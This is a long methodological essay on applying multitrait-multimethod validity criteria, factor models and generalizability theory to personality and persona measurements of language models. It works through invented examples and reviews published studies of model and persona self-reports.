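| Rated warmth | .18 | .20 | .25 | (.60) |

The matrix has four kinds of cell:

- Same trait, same method: the reliabilities, .90 and .60.
- Same trait, different methods: .55 for caution and .20 for warmth. Campbell and Fiske call these values the validity diagonal.
- Different traits, same method: .60 within the questionnaire and .25 within the ratings.
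- Different traits, different methods: .15 and .18. These scores have neither trait nor method in common, so they serve as a baseline.

Campbell and Fiske set four criteria for such a matrix. The first concerns convergent validity and the others discriminant validity.

1. The correlation between two measures of the same trait should be significantly above zero, and large enough to be worth pursuing.
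2. It should be higher than the correlations of those measures with different traits measured by different methods.
3. It should also be higher than their correlations with different traits measured by the same method.
4. The traits should show the same pattern of correlations with each other whichever methods the researcher uses.

Caution meets the first criterion because, with 40 models, the 95% confidence interval around .55 runs from about .29 to .74, which excludes zero. Caution also meets the second, because .55 is much higher than .15 and .18.

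These correlations fail the third criterion. The two measures of caution correlate at .55, which is higher than the .25 correlation between caution and warmth in the ratings but lower than the .60 correlation between them in the questionnaire. A model's description of its own caution therefore predicts how warm it will claim to be better than it predicts how cautious it will seem to people who read its conversations.

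Campbell and Fiske look for method variance by comparing correlations between different traits within a method and across methods. On the questionnaire, caution and warmth correlate at .60, against an average of about .17 across methods. Something about filling in the form seems to push the two scores up or down together, perhaps a tendency to claim any quality that sounds desirable. In the ratings, the two traits correlate at .25, which suggests a much smaller method effect. If the questionnaire correlation were high because cautious models really are warmer, the other correlations should be strong too, and they aren't.

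Differences in reliability complicate this comparison. Campbell and Fiske warn that an unreliable measure can exaggerate the apparent method variance in another, and the ratings here are much less reliable (.60) than the questionnaire (.90). The usual correction divides a correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. The caution correlation becomes .55/√(.90 × .60), or .75, and the correlation within the questionnaire becomes .60/.90, or .67, so caution now narrowly meets the third criterion.

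Even after the correction, the two traits correlate .67 within the questionnaire but only .20 and .24 across methods, which suggests that the questionnaire still inflates their correlation. The correction also raises the correlation within the ratings from .25 to .42, so the raters may also show a halo effect. The questionnaire probably contains real information about caution, mixed with a good deal of general self-praise. It could help to rank models by caution, but a profile that describes a model as "cautious and warm" deserves little trust.

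The evidence is weaker for warmth, whose correlation of .20 has a confidence interval from about −.12 to .48 and barely exceeds the baseline. Campbell and Fiske list three possible explanations for this kind of failure: neither method measures the trait adequately, only one of them does, or the trait is not a single thing. In the third case, describing oneself as warm and being warm to a user would be separate tendencies. The matrix can't show which explanation is right, but each suggests a different next step, such as running more conversations per model, writing a new questionnaire or replacing the one construct with two.

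The example can't test the fourth criterion, because two traits have only one correlation with each other, which is too few to show a pattern. Campbell and Fiske's best dataset covered 22 traits, on which 124 trainee clinical psychologists rated themselves and their teammates. Campbell and Fiske compared the 231 correlations between pairs of traits in the self-ratings with the same 231 in the teammates' ratings. The two sets correlated .84, so the traits were related in much the same way in both.

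Most of the studies of people that Campbell and Fiske examined met the criteria poorly. In one from 1934, schoolchildren's ratings of each other's courtesy and honesty correlated .74, but the courtesy ratings correlated only .13 with a word-association test of courtesy. Even among the trainee psychologists, self-ratings and teammates' ratings of assertiveness, one of the traits that did best, correlated only .46. Missing a criterion therefore doesn't set a language model's score apart from many scores for people, but those scores weren't valid either.

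A score that passes has also been distinguished only from the other traits in the matrix. A caution score that is distinct from warmth, for example, might still be indistinguishable from a habit of writing long answers.

The same reasoning works for measures other than questionnaires and ratings. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* applies it to benchmark rankings of models. It checks whether benchmarks of the same concept rank models more similarly than benchmarks of different concepts do, and whether benchmarks of different concepts agree more than expected when they share a method.

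### Trait, method and error

Campbell and Fiske compared correlations by eye and thought summary statistics premature. Later researchers wanted to estimate how much of each score comes from the trait and how much from the method. The natural model is

score = t × trait + m × method + error

where t and m, the loadings, say how strongly the score depends on each. If every score, trait and method factor has a variance of 1, t² is the share of the score's variance that comes from the trait and m² the share from the method. Conway, Lievens and colleagues (2004), in *Bias in the correlated uniqueness model for MTMM data*, set out what this model implies for any two scores:

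- Same trait, different methods: r = t₁t₂ + m₁m₂ρ(M)
- Different traits, different methods: r = t₁t₂ρ(T) + m₁m₂ρ(M)
- Different traits, same method: r = t₁t₂ρ(T) + m₁m₂

In these formulas, ρ(T) is the correlation between the two traits and ρ(M) is the correlation between the two methods. The second criterion is useful because any bias that the methods share, m₁m₂ρ(M), raises both of the first two correlations and leaves the gap between them unchanged. If this bias adds .15 to every correlation across methods in the example, then without it the caution correlation would be .40 and the baseline values would be 0 and .03. Campbell and Fiske therefore thought researchers could usually hope only for "relative validity", meaning evidence of something specific to the trait beyond what the methods share.

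The model is identified only if the data determine a single value for each unknown. The caution and warmth example has ten unknowns (four trait loadings, four method loadings and two correlations between factors) but only six correlations, so the researcher has to add restrictions. Suppose the two methods are unrelated, each trait affects its two scores equally, and each method affects its two scores equally. Then the trait accounts for 55% of the variance in questionnaire caution. Trait overlap accounts for about .165 (the average of .15 and .18) of the .60 correlation within the questionnaire, and the method accounts for the remaining .435. The method's share of the variance in questionnaire caution is therefore 43.5%, which leaves 1.5% for error.

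But a reliability of .90 means that 10% of the variance is error. At least one restriction must be wrong, and the six correlations aren't enough to tell which. If the correlation within the questionnaire had been .62 instead of .60, the error variance would have been −0.5%, which is impossible.

Results like this are common with real data. In *Confirmatory Factor Analyses of Multitrait-Multimethod Data*, Marsh and Bailey fitted the full model to 255 matrices from a long-running survey of schoolboys and 180 simulated ones, all with at least three traits and three methods. They got a usable solution for only 24% of the survey matrices and 22% of the simulated ones. In *A multitrait-multimethod model with minimal assumptions*, Eid (2000) notes that the model isn't identified in some cases, for example when all scores that depend on the same factor have equal loadings.

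One alternative, the correlated-uniqueness model, drops the method factors and allows the errors of scores from the same method to correlate. Marsh and Bailey got usable solutions from it for 99% and 96% of the same matrices. It still has seven unknowns for the six correlations in the example, so it would need a restriction there too. Its drawbacks are that it combines method variance with random error and requires assuming that different methods share no bias.

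If the methods are correlated, the model attributes their shared bias to the traits. Conway and colleagues reviewed 147 published matrices and simulated 3,600 more with realistic values. At the high end, with method loadings of .65 and a correlation of .50 between methods, shared bias adds .65 × .65 × .50, or about .21, to every correlation across methods. A trait that explains 36% of the variance would then seem to explain about 57%. The simulations confirmed that the bias is substantial when both the loadings and the correlation between methods are high. Earlier simulations had found little bias, but one of them used method loadings of at most .35, which add only about .07 even when the methods correlate at .60.

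Eid's own alternative has one fewer method factor than methods. The researcher picks one method as the standard and defines each trait as the error-free score on it. The method factors cover what the standard can't predict in the other methods' scores. If the ratings are the standard, "caution" means caution as the raters see it. With the reliabilities in the table, rated caution predicts 56% of the error-free variance in questionnaire caution (.75 squared), while the corresponding figure for warmth is only 7%.

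This gives the factors a clear meaning, and under mild conditions the model is identified with more than two traits or more than two methods. But the results depend on the choice of standard. When Eid reanalysed ratings of managers by themselves, their supervisors and their subordinates, the model fitted best with the self-ratings as the standard. Any bias in the standard also becomes part of the definition of the trait, so the questionnaire is a poor choice if a researcher suspects that AI models describe themselves too favourably.

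Experts still haven't agreed on the best model for multitrait-multimethod data, according to Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*. They return to Campbell and Fiske's criteria, but use several items for each combination of trait and method to estimate correlations free of measurement error, then test statistically whether the correlations that should be higher under those criteria are. They also argue that the methods can be as interesting as the traits, for instance when the "methods" are school subjects or occasions. Their illustration uses data on 18,047 people. For a study of a few dozen AI models, the plain matrix with its reliabilities is probably more informative than any of the factor models, because a reader can see which numbers the conclusion depends on.

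### Six facets of simulated personas

The most detailed use of the criteria on language-model personas is in *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026), by Zhang, Tan and colleagues, a team led by researchers at the Chinese technology company Tencent. They study user simulators, which are language models instructed to act as particular users so that developers can train and test assistants on them. Developers often have only one short chat from the real user and no personality record to compare the simulation with, so Zhang and colleagues ask whether the simulation is at least consistent with itself.

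They measure six facets, or narrower parts, of the Big Five traits: assertiveness, respectfulness, productiveness, emotional volatility, intellectual curiosity and creative imagination. Each persona goes through three methods, which Zhang and colleagues call channels:

- A self-report questionnaire with 18 items. The persona fills it in five times with the items in a different order, and the facet score is the median.
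- Thirty everyday scenarios with a fixed list of possible actions. Every action has a score from 1 to 5, so this channel needs no judge.
- Eighteen open-ended prompts that ask the persona to recount how it behaved. An LLM judge scores each answer three times against a rubric.

One set of personas has 75 well-documented figures, 40 fictional and 35 real, from a website where people vote on personalities. Zhang and colleagues had four models enact these figures and described them in five ways, from just a name to an explicit list of traits. Each of the 20 combinations of model and description has six facets and three pairs of channels, which makes 360 tests. They calculated the correlations across the 75 personas.

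The correlation between scores for the same facet from different channels averaged .73. The table shows how often these correlations met Campbell and Fiske's first three criteria.

| Criterion | Share of the 360 tests that met it |
|---|---|
| Same-facet correlation significantly above zero | 99% |
| Higher than correlations between different facets in different channels | 79% |
| Higher than correlations between different facets in the same channel | 71% |
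| All three | 68% |

The comparisons with other facets show that in nearly a third of the tests, the agreement between channels wasn't clearly about the facet in question. Without those comparisons, the .73 and the 99% that Zhang and colleagues report would have made the scores look almost flawless. The 360 tests are not independent, because the same 75 personas appear in every combination, so the 68% pass rate describes this set of tests and isn't the probability that a new facet would pass.

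The failures were concentrated in a few facets. Respectfulness and emotional volatility met all three criteria in all of their 60 tests. Creative imagination's convergent correlations exceeded the correlations between different facets across channels in only 33% of its tests, and those within a channel in only 18%. Zhang and colleagues think that its scores partly reflect method variance. Another possible reason is that creative imagination and intellectual curiosity belong to the same Big Five trait, open-mindedness, while each of the other four facets comes from a different trait. A high correlation between the two might be real, which would make them the hardest pair in the study to tell apart.

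Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis on personas built from single conversations in two public chat collections, WildChat and LMSYS, with 100 personas from each. The average same-facet correlation was .69 for WildChat and .61 for LMSYS, and 75% and 63% of the tests, respectively, met all three criteria. Respectfulness and emotional volatility again passed every test, and creative imagination and intellectual curiosity were again the weakest.

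### Profiles that look alike

Zhang and colleagues also report a second kind of correlation, which is easy to confuse with the first. They correlate each persona's six self-reported facet scores with its six scores from another channel. For the documented figures, these profile correlations averaged between .74 and .92, depending on how the researchers described the persona.

A profile correlation can be high simply because the personas are alike. If nearly all personas are respectful and few are volatile, any persona's behaviour will resemble any other persona's self-report. Zhang and colleagues checked for this by trying to match each persona's behaviour to the right self-report out of 75. The matches were correct 15% of the time using scenario choices and 10% of the time using open-ended answers, against 1.3% by chance. So the profiles contain some information specific to each persona,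 but far less than a correlation of .9 might suggest.

In a more extreme case, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, estimated 26 psychological characteristics of the writers of 5,001 Reddit posts in two ways, one starting from word lists and the other from patterns a language model found in the text. The two methods' scores for the same characteristic correlated .06 on average, and correlations between different characteristics were similarly low. Yet the two methods' profiles of individual posts correlated .71 on average.

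A same-trait correlation of .06 that is no higher than the baseline clearly fails Campbell and Fiske's criteria. Harry and colleagues conclude that the methods capture the same constructs with different calibrations, but calibration doesn't affect a correlation. If one method always gave scores twice as high as the other, the two would still correlate perfectly. The .71 may only show that both methods give the typical post a similar profile, particularly as the scales have different ranges and the formula uses unstandardised scores.

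The pass rates of Zhang and colleagues don't have this problem, because they come from correlations across personas.

### What three channels from one model can't show

All three channels in the persona study depend on the same model reading the same persona description. Zhang and colleagues say their tests therefore can't rule out a bias the channels share.

The tests are evidence against one kind of shared bias, in which a model gives some personas high scores on everything. With that bias, scores on all six facets would rise and fall together, and the correlations between different facets would be as high as those for the same facet. The results for respectfulness and emotional volatility don't fit this pattern.

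A stereotype is harder to detect. Suppose a model reads a chat in which someone debugs a program, and it assumes that programmers are curious but unassertive. The persona will then report high curiosity and low assertiveness, and its choices and stories will fit the same stereotype. Other personas will get other stereotypes. The methods will agree on each facet, the facets will remain distinct, and each persona's behaviour will match its own self-report best. The scores will meet every criterion even if the actual programmer is incurious and assertive. In the factor model, the stereotype would count as trait variance because it is specific to a facet and common to all the methods.

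Public votes on the documented figures' personalities allow a partial check. When the models worked from raw dialogue, the profile correlations between behaviour and self-report were .65 to .78, depending on the model, but those between behaviour and the public votes were only .47 to .55. Shared bias could explain the gap, but so could noise in the votes, which concern the broad Big Five traits and not the six facets. Zhang and colleagues say they can't separate the two explanations.

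Developers can use the results as they stand to judge whether a simulator enacts one recognisable persona across different tasks, even if that persona is a stereotype, but not to judge whether an assistant will work for the real user. Zhang and colleagues therefore present their measure as a check on internal consistency, not on resemblance to a person.

Changing the judge doesn't solve the problem, because the answers still come from the same model. When Zhang and colleagues rescored the open-ended answers with two other judges, the correlations moved by only about .02 on average. They suggest getting the self-report from a separate model, or from the human user where possible. The human seems the much better choice, because another language model trained on similar text may describe programmers in the same way.

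## Whether the subjects are models, personas or runs

Zhang and colleagues calculated their correlations across 75 personas, while the invented caution and warmth matrix used 40 models. These correlations measure different things, because a correlation only describes how two scores vary together across a particular set of subjects. In psychology the subjects are usually people, but a researcher who studies language models has to decide what counts as one subject (the unit of analysis).

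| One subject is | What differs between subjects | What a positive correlation between caution and warmth would mean |
|---|---|---|
| A model | Training, size, developer | More cautious models are also warmer |
| A persona | The character description in the prompt | When a model enacts a more cautious character, it makes the character warmer too |
| A conversation | The user, the topic and what came before | A model is warmer in the conversations where it is more cautious |
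| A run | Only the random draw of tokens | When chance makes a model's answers more cautious, they also come out warmer |

Someone choosing between two models needs to know how models differ, and someone building simulated users needs to know how personas differ.

Answers that don't vary can't be correlated. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a 60-item Big Five questionnaire without assigning personas. Even at a temperature of 1, the models answered most items the same way every time. Adding 100 short persona descriptions produced usable variation, but it also changed the subjects from runs to personas.

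Sühr and colleagues ask whether GPT-4 is one individual whose answers vary a little, or a population from which each prompt draws a different individual. They note that researchers disagree. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) explicitly treats each model as an individual. Either choice can work, but a result for one kind of subject doesn't carry over to the other.

### One set of scores, two opposite correlations

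Suppose three models each play a gambler, a gardener and a nurse, and raters score each combination from 1 to 5 for caution and warmth. Each cell of this invented table gives the caution score first and the warmth score second.

| | Gambler | Gardener | Nurse | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.8, 2.2 | 2.8, 3.2 | 3.8, 4.2 | 2.8, 3.2 |
| Model B | 2.0, 2.0 | 3.0, 3.0 | 4.0, 4.0 | 3.0, 3.0 |
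| Model C | 2.2, 1.8 | 3.2, 2.8 | 4.2, 3.8 | 3.2, 2.8 |

Within each model, the more cautious personas are also warmer, and the correlation across personas is +1. But the more cautious models are colder, and the correlation across the models' averages is −1. A researcher who pools all nine pairs of scores gets +.92, because the personas differ so much more than the models do. When both traits divide their variance in the same way, as they do here,

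r(pooled) = P × r(personas) + M × r(models)

where P and M are the shares of variance that come from personas and from models. Here P is about 96% and M about 4%, so the pooled correlation is .96 − .04 = .92. A customer who read that figure and chose the most cautious model in the hope of getting a warm one would end up with the coldest of the three.

Real correlations are weaker than these, but they too can change sign between populations. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) compared 20,993 people with 56 models on a 300-item Big Five inventory. Some of its neuroticism items describe a neurotic person ("I worry about things") and others describe the opposite ("I keep my cool"). Average agreement with the two kinds of item correlated at −.82 across people, as expected if people who worry tend not to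 keep their cool, but at +.68 across models.

The explanation of Meyer and colleagues is that each answer combines a trait with a bias towards one end of the scale. The trait pushes the two averages in opposite directions and the bias pushes them in the same direction, so

covariance = variance of the bias − variance of the trait

By the study's estimate, bias accounts for 81–90% of the variation between models on the five traits, but only 9–16% of the variation between people, who differ mostly in the traits themselves. Evidence that the inventory is valid for people therefore gives little support for using the same inventory to compare models.

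### Eighteen models, 1,250 prompts each

*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) was probably the first full multitrait-multimethod study of model personality, and it used prompts as its subjects. It tested 18 models from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families. A later version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025.

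Each model answered two Big Five inventories, the 300-item IPIP-NEO and the 44-item BFI, one item at a time with no memory of its earlier answers. Each item followed one of 50 short biographies, which gave details such as a love of gardening or a job in advertising. The researchers combined the biographies with five ways of introducing the item and five ways of describing the rating scale, giving 50 × 5 × 5 = 1,250 prompt variations. They used the same variations for both inventories, so every IPIP-NEO score had a matching BFI score.

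They then correlated the two sets of scores across the 1,250 variations, separately for each model. The study therefore contains 18 matrices, none of which compares one model with another.

For convergent validity, Serapio-García and colleagues required scores for the same trait on the two inventories to correlate at .60 or more. For discriminant validity, they required this correlation to exceed the correlations between different traits on the two inventories by at least .40 on average. This discriminant rule is Campbell and Fiske's second criterion with a fixed margin, but it leaves out correlations between different traits within one inventory, so it doesn't test their third criterion. The .40 margin is a conventional cut-off for calling a correlation "moderate", and Big Five theory doesn't require a gap of that size.

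The table shows averages over the five traits for some of the models. Base models have only been trained to predict text, while instruction-tuned models have also been trained to follow instructions. Sizes are in billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

| Model | Training | Same trait | Different traits | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B | Base | .05 | .29 | −.24 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | Instruction-tuned | .69 | .46 | .23 |
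| Flan-PaLM 62B | Instruction-tuned | .87 | .46 | .41 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | Instruction-tuned | .90 | .39 | .51 |
| Llama 2 70B | Base | .00 | .03 | −.02 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | Instruction-tuned | .59 | .44 | .15 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | Instruction-tuned | .80 | .39 | .42 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Instruction-tuned | .84 | .55 | .28 |
| GPT-4o | Instruction-tuned | .90 | .42 | .48 |

All six base models failed, with same-trait correlations of .05 or less. Among the instruction-tuned models, the larger ones generally did better. Seven of the 18 reached a gap of .40 by these figures, but only five did in the paper's summary table, which lists slightly smaller gaps for Llama 2-Chat 70B and GPT-4o mini. GPT-3.5 Turbo failed the discriminant test despite a same-trait correlation of .84.

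The averages also hide weak traits. For Flan-PaLM 8B, the two neuroticism scores correlated above .80 and the two openness scores below .40.

### Biographies as subjects

One objection is that the researchers supplied the variation. If one biography mentions hard partying and another mentions crippling shyness, a competent reader can guess how each person would answer both inventories. High correlations then show that the model draws similar conclusions from the same biography twice. Base models lacked this ability, but having it isn't evidence that the model has a personality of its own.

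The number of subjects is also smaller than it looks, because each biography appears in 25 of the 1,250 variations. A rough formula for the number of independent subjects behind a correlation is

n(effective) = n / (1 + (m − 1) × a × b)

where m is the number of subjects in each group, and a and b say how strongly members of the same group correlate on each of the two scores. If both were .9 for variations that share a biography, the 1,250 variations would be worth about 61 independent subjects. A correlation of .90 would still be clearly high, but one of .20 would no longer differ significantly from zero. Even the 50 biographies overlap. Two describe a widow who wants to be a famous photographer, and two describe an East Asian man called Tom who loves pizza.

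The other objection is that the two inventories use similar methods. Both ask for self-ratings on five-point scales, and the prompts around the items match, so agreement between them is much closer to reliability than to validity.

Serapio-García and colleagues give several reasons for the design. The analysis needed a source of variation that neither a single score per model nor repeated sampling from one prompt would have supplied. The biographies are reproducible, and they allow a model's answers on one test to be linked to its answers on another. Varying the instructions checks whether the scores stay stable when the wording changes. The two inventories differ in length and come from different research traditions, one based on descriptive statements and the other on the adjectives people use for personality.

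The researchers also ran a test to address the problem of shared method. They had the strongest model from each of four families write social media posts under 2,250 prompts that assigned a level of one Big Five trait, from "extremely" low to "extremely" high. A separate text-analysis tool then estimated personality from the posts. These estimates correlated .67 on average with the models' questionnaire scores, compared with .38 in earlier research on people.

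This is better evidence than a second questionnaire, because the tool rated text the model had written for another purpose. But the same prompt influenced both scores, and the prompts covered a much wider range than most groups of people do. If two measures share a signal with variance S and each adds independent noise with variance N, they correlate at S/(S + N). With N = 1, raising S from 0.6 to 2 raises the correlation from .38 to .67. The higher correlation could therefore come from more extreme subjects, with no gain in accuracy.

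Serapio-García and colleagues concede that duplicated biographies don't provide the random individual variation that factor analysis needs, and they ran a factor analysis only as an exploration. Sühr and colleagues relied on factor analysis and got much less favourable results. Across 100 personas, none of their three models reproduced the five separate traits found in people, and only GPT-4 showed even a limited tendency to give opposite answers to opposite items. Sühr and colleagues suggest that the longer inventory may work better, or that PaLM models may be better at simulating people.

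The study supports the claim that some large instruction-tuned models can express a described personality consistently across two questionnaires and, to some extent, in the text they write. It doesn't show that GPT-4o is more agreeable than Llama 2-Chat, or that either model has an agreeableness score worth comparing.

### How much the models themselves differ

In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) tested whether Big Five scores distinguish language models. They first assessed how well the items of five inventories suited language models, and found that only adapted items were adequate. They then gave the best inventory to 244 models from 49 families.

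Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the total variance in scores. Four of the five traits correlated so strongly, at .92 or higher, that they effectively formed one trait. In GPT-4o's matrix, by contrast, different traits correlated .42 on average.

These results are compatible, because the biographies can vary in many ways while models may differ mainly in one. Zierahn and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that the tuning shifted scores towards socially desirable traits. If some models have learned to give more flattering answers than others, scores on several desirable traits will rise and fall together across models. A matrix built from models would then fail the discriminant test even if each model could enact five distinct traits on request.

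The 3% depends partly on what else varied in the study. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* found detectable differences between nine models on 19 of 20 dimensions. It held the instructions and the order of items constant, which left less other variation to obscure differences between models. A difference can also be statistically significant but account for little of the variance, if the measurements are precise enough. The 3% may be specific to the Big Five as well. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), self-reports tied to particular behaviours ranked models consistently even while the models enacted personas, with intraclass correlations of at least .85.

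A study's design can strongly affect how much of the variance the persona and the model each explain. *Stable Personas* used personas with low, moderate and high ADHD symptoms, whose self-reports averaged 1.2, 18.5 and 29.0 on a scale from 0 to 36. The persona explained about 90% of the variance and the model less than 3%, largely because the personas were chosen to differ this much.

The model's share of the variance is larger when persona variance is left out. For self-reports it is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.5 + 6.8), or about 4%, where 0.5 is the share for prompt format and 6.8 the unexplained share. For observers' ratings it is 2.6/(2.6 + 0.6 + 7.2), or 25%. These figures may still be too low, because the analysis counts as a model effect only differences that are the same for every persona, and treats differences that vary by persona as unexplained variance. For example, the average self-report for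 the moderate persona was 15.7 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 22.1 with GPT OSS, but the extremes for the high persona were Llama 3.3 and Gemini 3 Pro.

The same study includes a condition with no persona, which comes closest to measuring the models themselves. Self-reports and observers' ratings of symptoms rise together across the assigned personas, but they diverge in this condition. The models' self-reports averaged 14.7, not far below the moderate persona's, while observers' ratings of their writing averaged only 2.2.

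### Changes within a conversation

The subjects can also be different moments in one conversation. In its second experiment, *Stable Personas* had the models talk for 18 turns with a neutral partner that asked simple questions, and measured the personas after turns 6, 12 and 18. The table shows the average change in score from turn 6 to turn 18.

| Persona | Self-report | Observers' rating |
|---|---|---|
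| High symptoms | +0.20 | −3.50 |
| Moderate symptoms | 0.00 | −2.40 |
| Low symptoms | +0.18 | +0.19 |
| No persona | Not given separately | +0.40 |

The self-reports stayed flat while the observer-rated behaviour faded. A self-report that separates a high-symptom persona from a low-symptom one almost perfectly can therefore fail to reflect a change in how strongly a model enacts either one. The fading also varied by model. For the high-symptom persona, GPT 5.1's rating fell by 5.5 points and Claude's by 1.6.

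Some of the decline may come from the raters. They read the whole conversation up to each checkpoint, so they had more to read at later checkpoints, and their agreement fell from .83 at turn 6 to .69 at turn 18.

In the variance analysis, the turn accounted for only 1.3% of the variance in observers' ratings and none of the variance in self-reports. The 1.3% makes the fading look trivial because differences between personas make up most of the total variance, and because the analysis estimates a single change for all personas, when the four changes in observers' ratings average only −1.3 points. The change for each persona is a better measure of whether it fades, since the turn's share of the total variance depends on which other personas the researchers included.

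### Models that share a developer

When the subjects are models, researchers also have to consider whether those models are independent of one another. Models from one developer often share training data and methods, and an instruction-tuned model starts from its base model's weights. Testing five such models may therefore provide little more information than testing one.

Models from the same developer vary in how similar they are. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had almost identical profiles, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite clearly differed. Researchers therefore can't correct for shared origin by the same amount in every case and have to estimate the similarity from their data.

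The formula for biographies that appear more than once also applies to families of models. The 244 models in Zierahn and colleagues' study average about five per family. If models from the same family correlated at .7 on both traits, the 244 would be equivalent to about 83 independent models. At .95, they would be equivalent to about 53, hardly more than one per family.

A single developer can also create a pattern that looks general. If one company trains its models to be both cautious and warm, adding five of them to a small sample can produce a correlation between the two traits that doesn't hold among other developers' models. A simple check is to repeat the analysis, leaving out each developer's models in turn. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* reports this check, and one of its five factors changed considerably without OpenAI's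 four models.

Such losses matter more when a study includes few models. To differ significantly from zero at the usual 5% level, a correlation has to exceed about .67 with nine independent models and .40 with 25. A study needs about 85 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of .30. The multitrait-multimethod criteria require even more models, because they depend on differences between correlations.

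Extra runs and personas make each model's score more precise, but they don't increase the number of models being compared. Serapio-García and colleagues collected more than half a million questionnaire answers from each model, but a comparison between models in their study has at most 18 subjects, from four developers.

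## When variation is error and when it is the thing measured

Chance differences between runs tend to cancel out in a model's average score. For a stability score, however, those differences are the data.

Suppose a model scores 4.1 on a caution questionnaire on Monday and 3.2 on Tuesday. The gap counts as error if we want to know how cautious the model is, but it is the result if we want to know how stable the model is. We can't tell from the two scores whether the questionnaire is unreliable or the model is unstable. The same problem affects scores that count disagreement between repeated answers as incoherence, and drift scores that use run-to-run variation as their baseline.

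A stability score also has its own reliability. Suppose the standard deviation of caution scores over 30 runs is 0.10 for one model and 0.50 for another, and 30 more runs give 0.11 and 0.48. The standard deviation then reliably captures some difference between the models, even though the second model's individual caution scores are unreliable. The nature of that difference depends on where the variation comes from.

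### Separating the sources

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, divides the variance in a set of scores among the conditions that produced it. In the simplest design, every model answers every item several times in every wording, order and language. The researcher then estimates how much variance each condition adds.

In the invented caution questionnaire, the models' average scores had a variance of 0.09 and repeated runs added 0.01, which gave a reliability of 0.9. But all the runs used one version of the questionnaire, so the 0.09 may include much more than general differences in self-rated caution. It might break down like this:

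| Source | What varies | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Some models rate themselves as more cautious in every version | 0.030 |
| Item | Another 20 items would favour different models | 0.005 |
| Wording | A paraphrase raises some models' scores and lowers others' | 0.015 |
| Order | The same happens when the items change places | 0.005 |
| Language | The same happens in translation | 0.025 |
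| Session | Models react differently to what came earlier in the conversation | 0.010 |
| Sampling | The random draw of tokens | 0.010 |

Rerunning the same version changes only the sampling, so 90% of the variance recurs each time. But only 30% of the variance would remain if the items, wording, order, language and session changed. This .30 is the generalizability coefficient, the reliability of a claim that extends beyond one version of the test.

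Researchers can then calculate how best to allocate additional runs. Giving each model the same version 250 times removes nearly all the sampling noise but raises the coefficient only from .30 to .33. Spreading the 250 runs over five wordings, five orders, two languages and five kinds of earlier conversation raises it to .56, if these sources of variation don't interact. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends starting with a small pilot study across the factors that vary in actual use.

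In a trait score, all variance except that between models is error. Which variance counts as error in a stability score depends on the claim being tested. If a company claims that its model stays equally cautious whatever the user talked about earlier, the session variance is what the score should measure, and the rest is error. The company would also need a separate estimate for its own model, because the table gives one figure for all models together.

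The table leaves out changes that all models share. If a paraphrase lowers every model's score by 0.3, the ranking stays the same, but each model looks unstable when examined alone. The most likely explanation is that the new wording is harder to agree with, so researchers should usually subtract the shared change before calling any one model unstable.

Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, used this theory to study models' preferences about 15 outcomes, such as shutdown and the loss of memory between conversations. Eight models answered five times in each of five formats, such as choosing between two outcomes or giving an exchange rate between them. Only 12.4% of the variance that distinguished one model's preferences from another's carried over between formats, and the other 87.6% depended on the format.

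The generalizability coefficient was .348 for the average of all five formats, which implies only about .10 for a single format. Reaching .80 would take 5 × (.652/.348) × (.80/.20), or about 38 formats. The analysis covers only five of the models, because the other three, including Claude, gave too few usable answers. The formats are so different that they may not measure the same preferences, so the 87.6% isn't evidence that the models' preferences are unstable.

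### How many runs a spread needs

A standard deviation from a few runs is a rough estimate. If the scores from k runs are normally distributed with a true standard deviation of σ, the estimated variance has a standard error of σ²√(2/(k − 1)). Taking the square root of a variance halves its relative error, so

standard error of the standard deviation ≈ σ / √(2(k − 1))

This is about 50% of the true value for three runs, 35% for five, 13% for 30 and 4% for 250.

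In the invented report, the standard deviation of 0.10 came from 30 runs, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.08 to 0.13. With five runs, it would run from 0.06 to 0.29. If two models are compared using five runs each, one model's standard deviation has to be more than three times the other's for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. With 30 runs each, a ratio of about 1.45 is enough.

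The number of runs therefore affects the reliability of the stability score. Suppose the models' true standard deviations across runs have a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.03. With five runs per model, each estimate has a standard error of about 0.035, so the reliability is .0009/(.0009 + .00125), or .42. With 30 runs, it is .84.

These figures assume a normal distribution, but a model's lapses may be rare and large. If a model gives a completely different set of answers in one run out of 50, a study of 30 runs has a 55% chance of missing it. Researchers concerned with such lapses need far more runs and should report how often the lapses occur as well as the standard deviation.

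### Unstable models or poor questionnaires

*Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2025; presented at the 2026 AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence) describes PERSIST, a set of tests with enough runs to avoid most of these sampling problems. It covers 25 open models and more than two million answers. The models rated themselves from 1 to 5 on 71 statements, 44 about the Big Five and 27 about Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. The main measure of instability was the standard deviation of a model's answers to the same statement.

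Most of the tests used a temperature of 0, so the variation came mainly from what the researchers changed:

- Order: asking the questions in 250 random orders changed the answers. Even models with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3.
- Size: larger models varied less.
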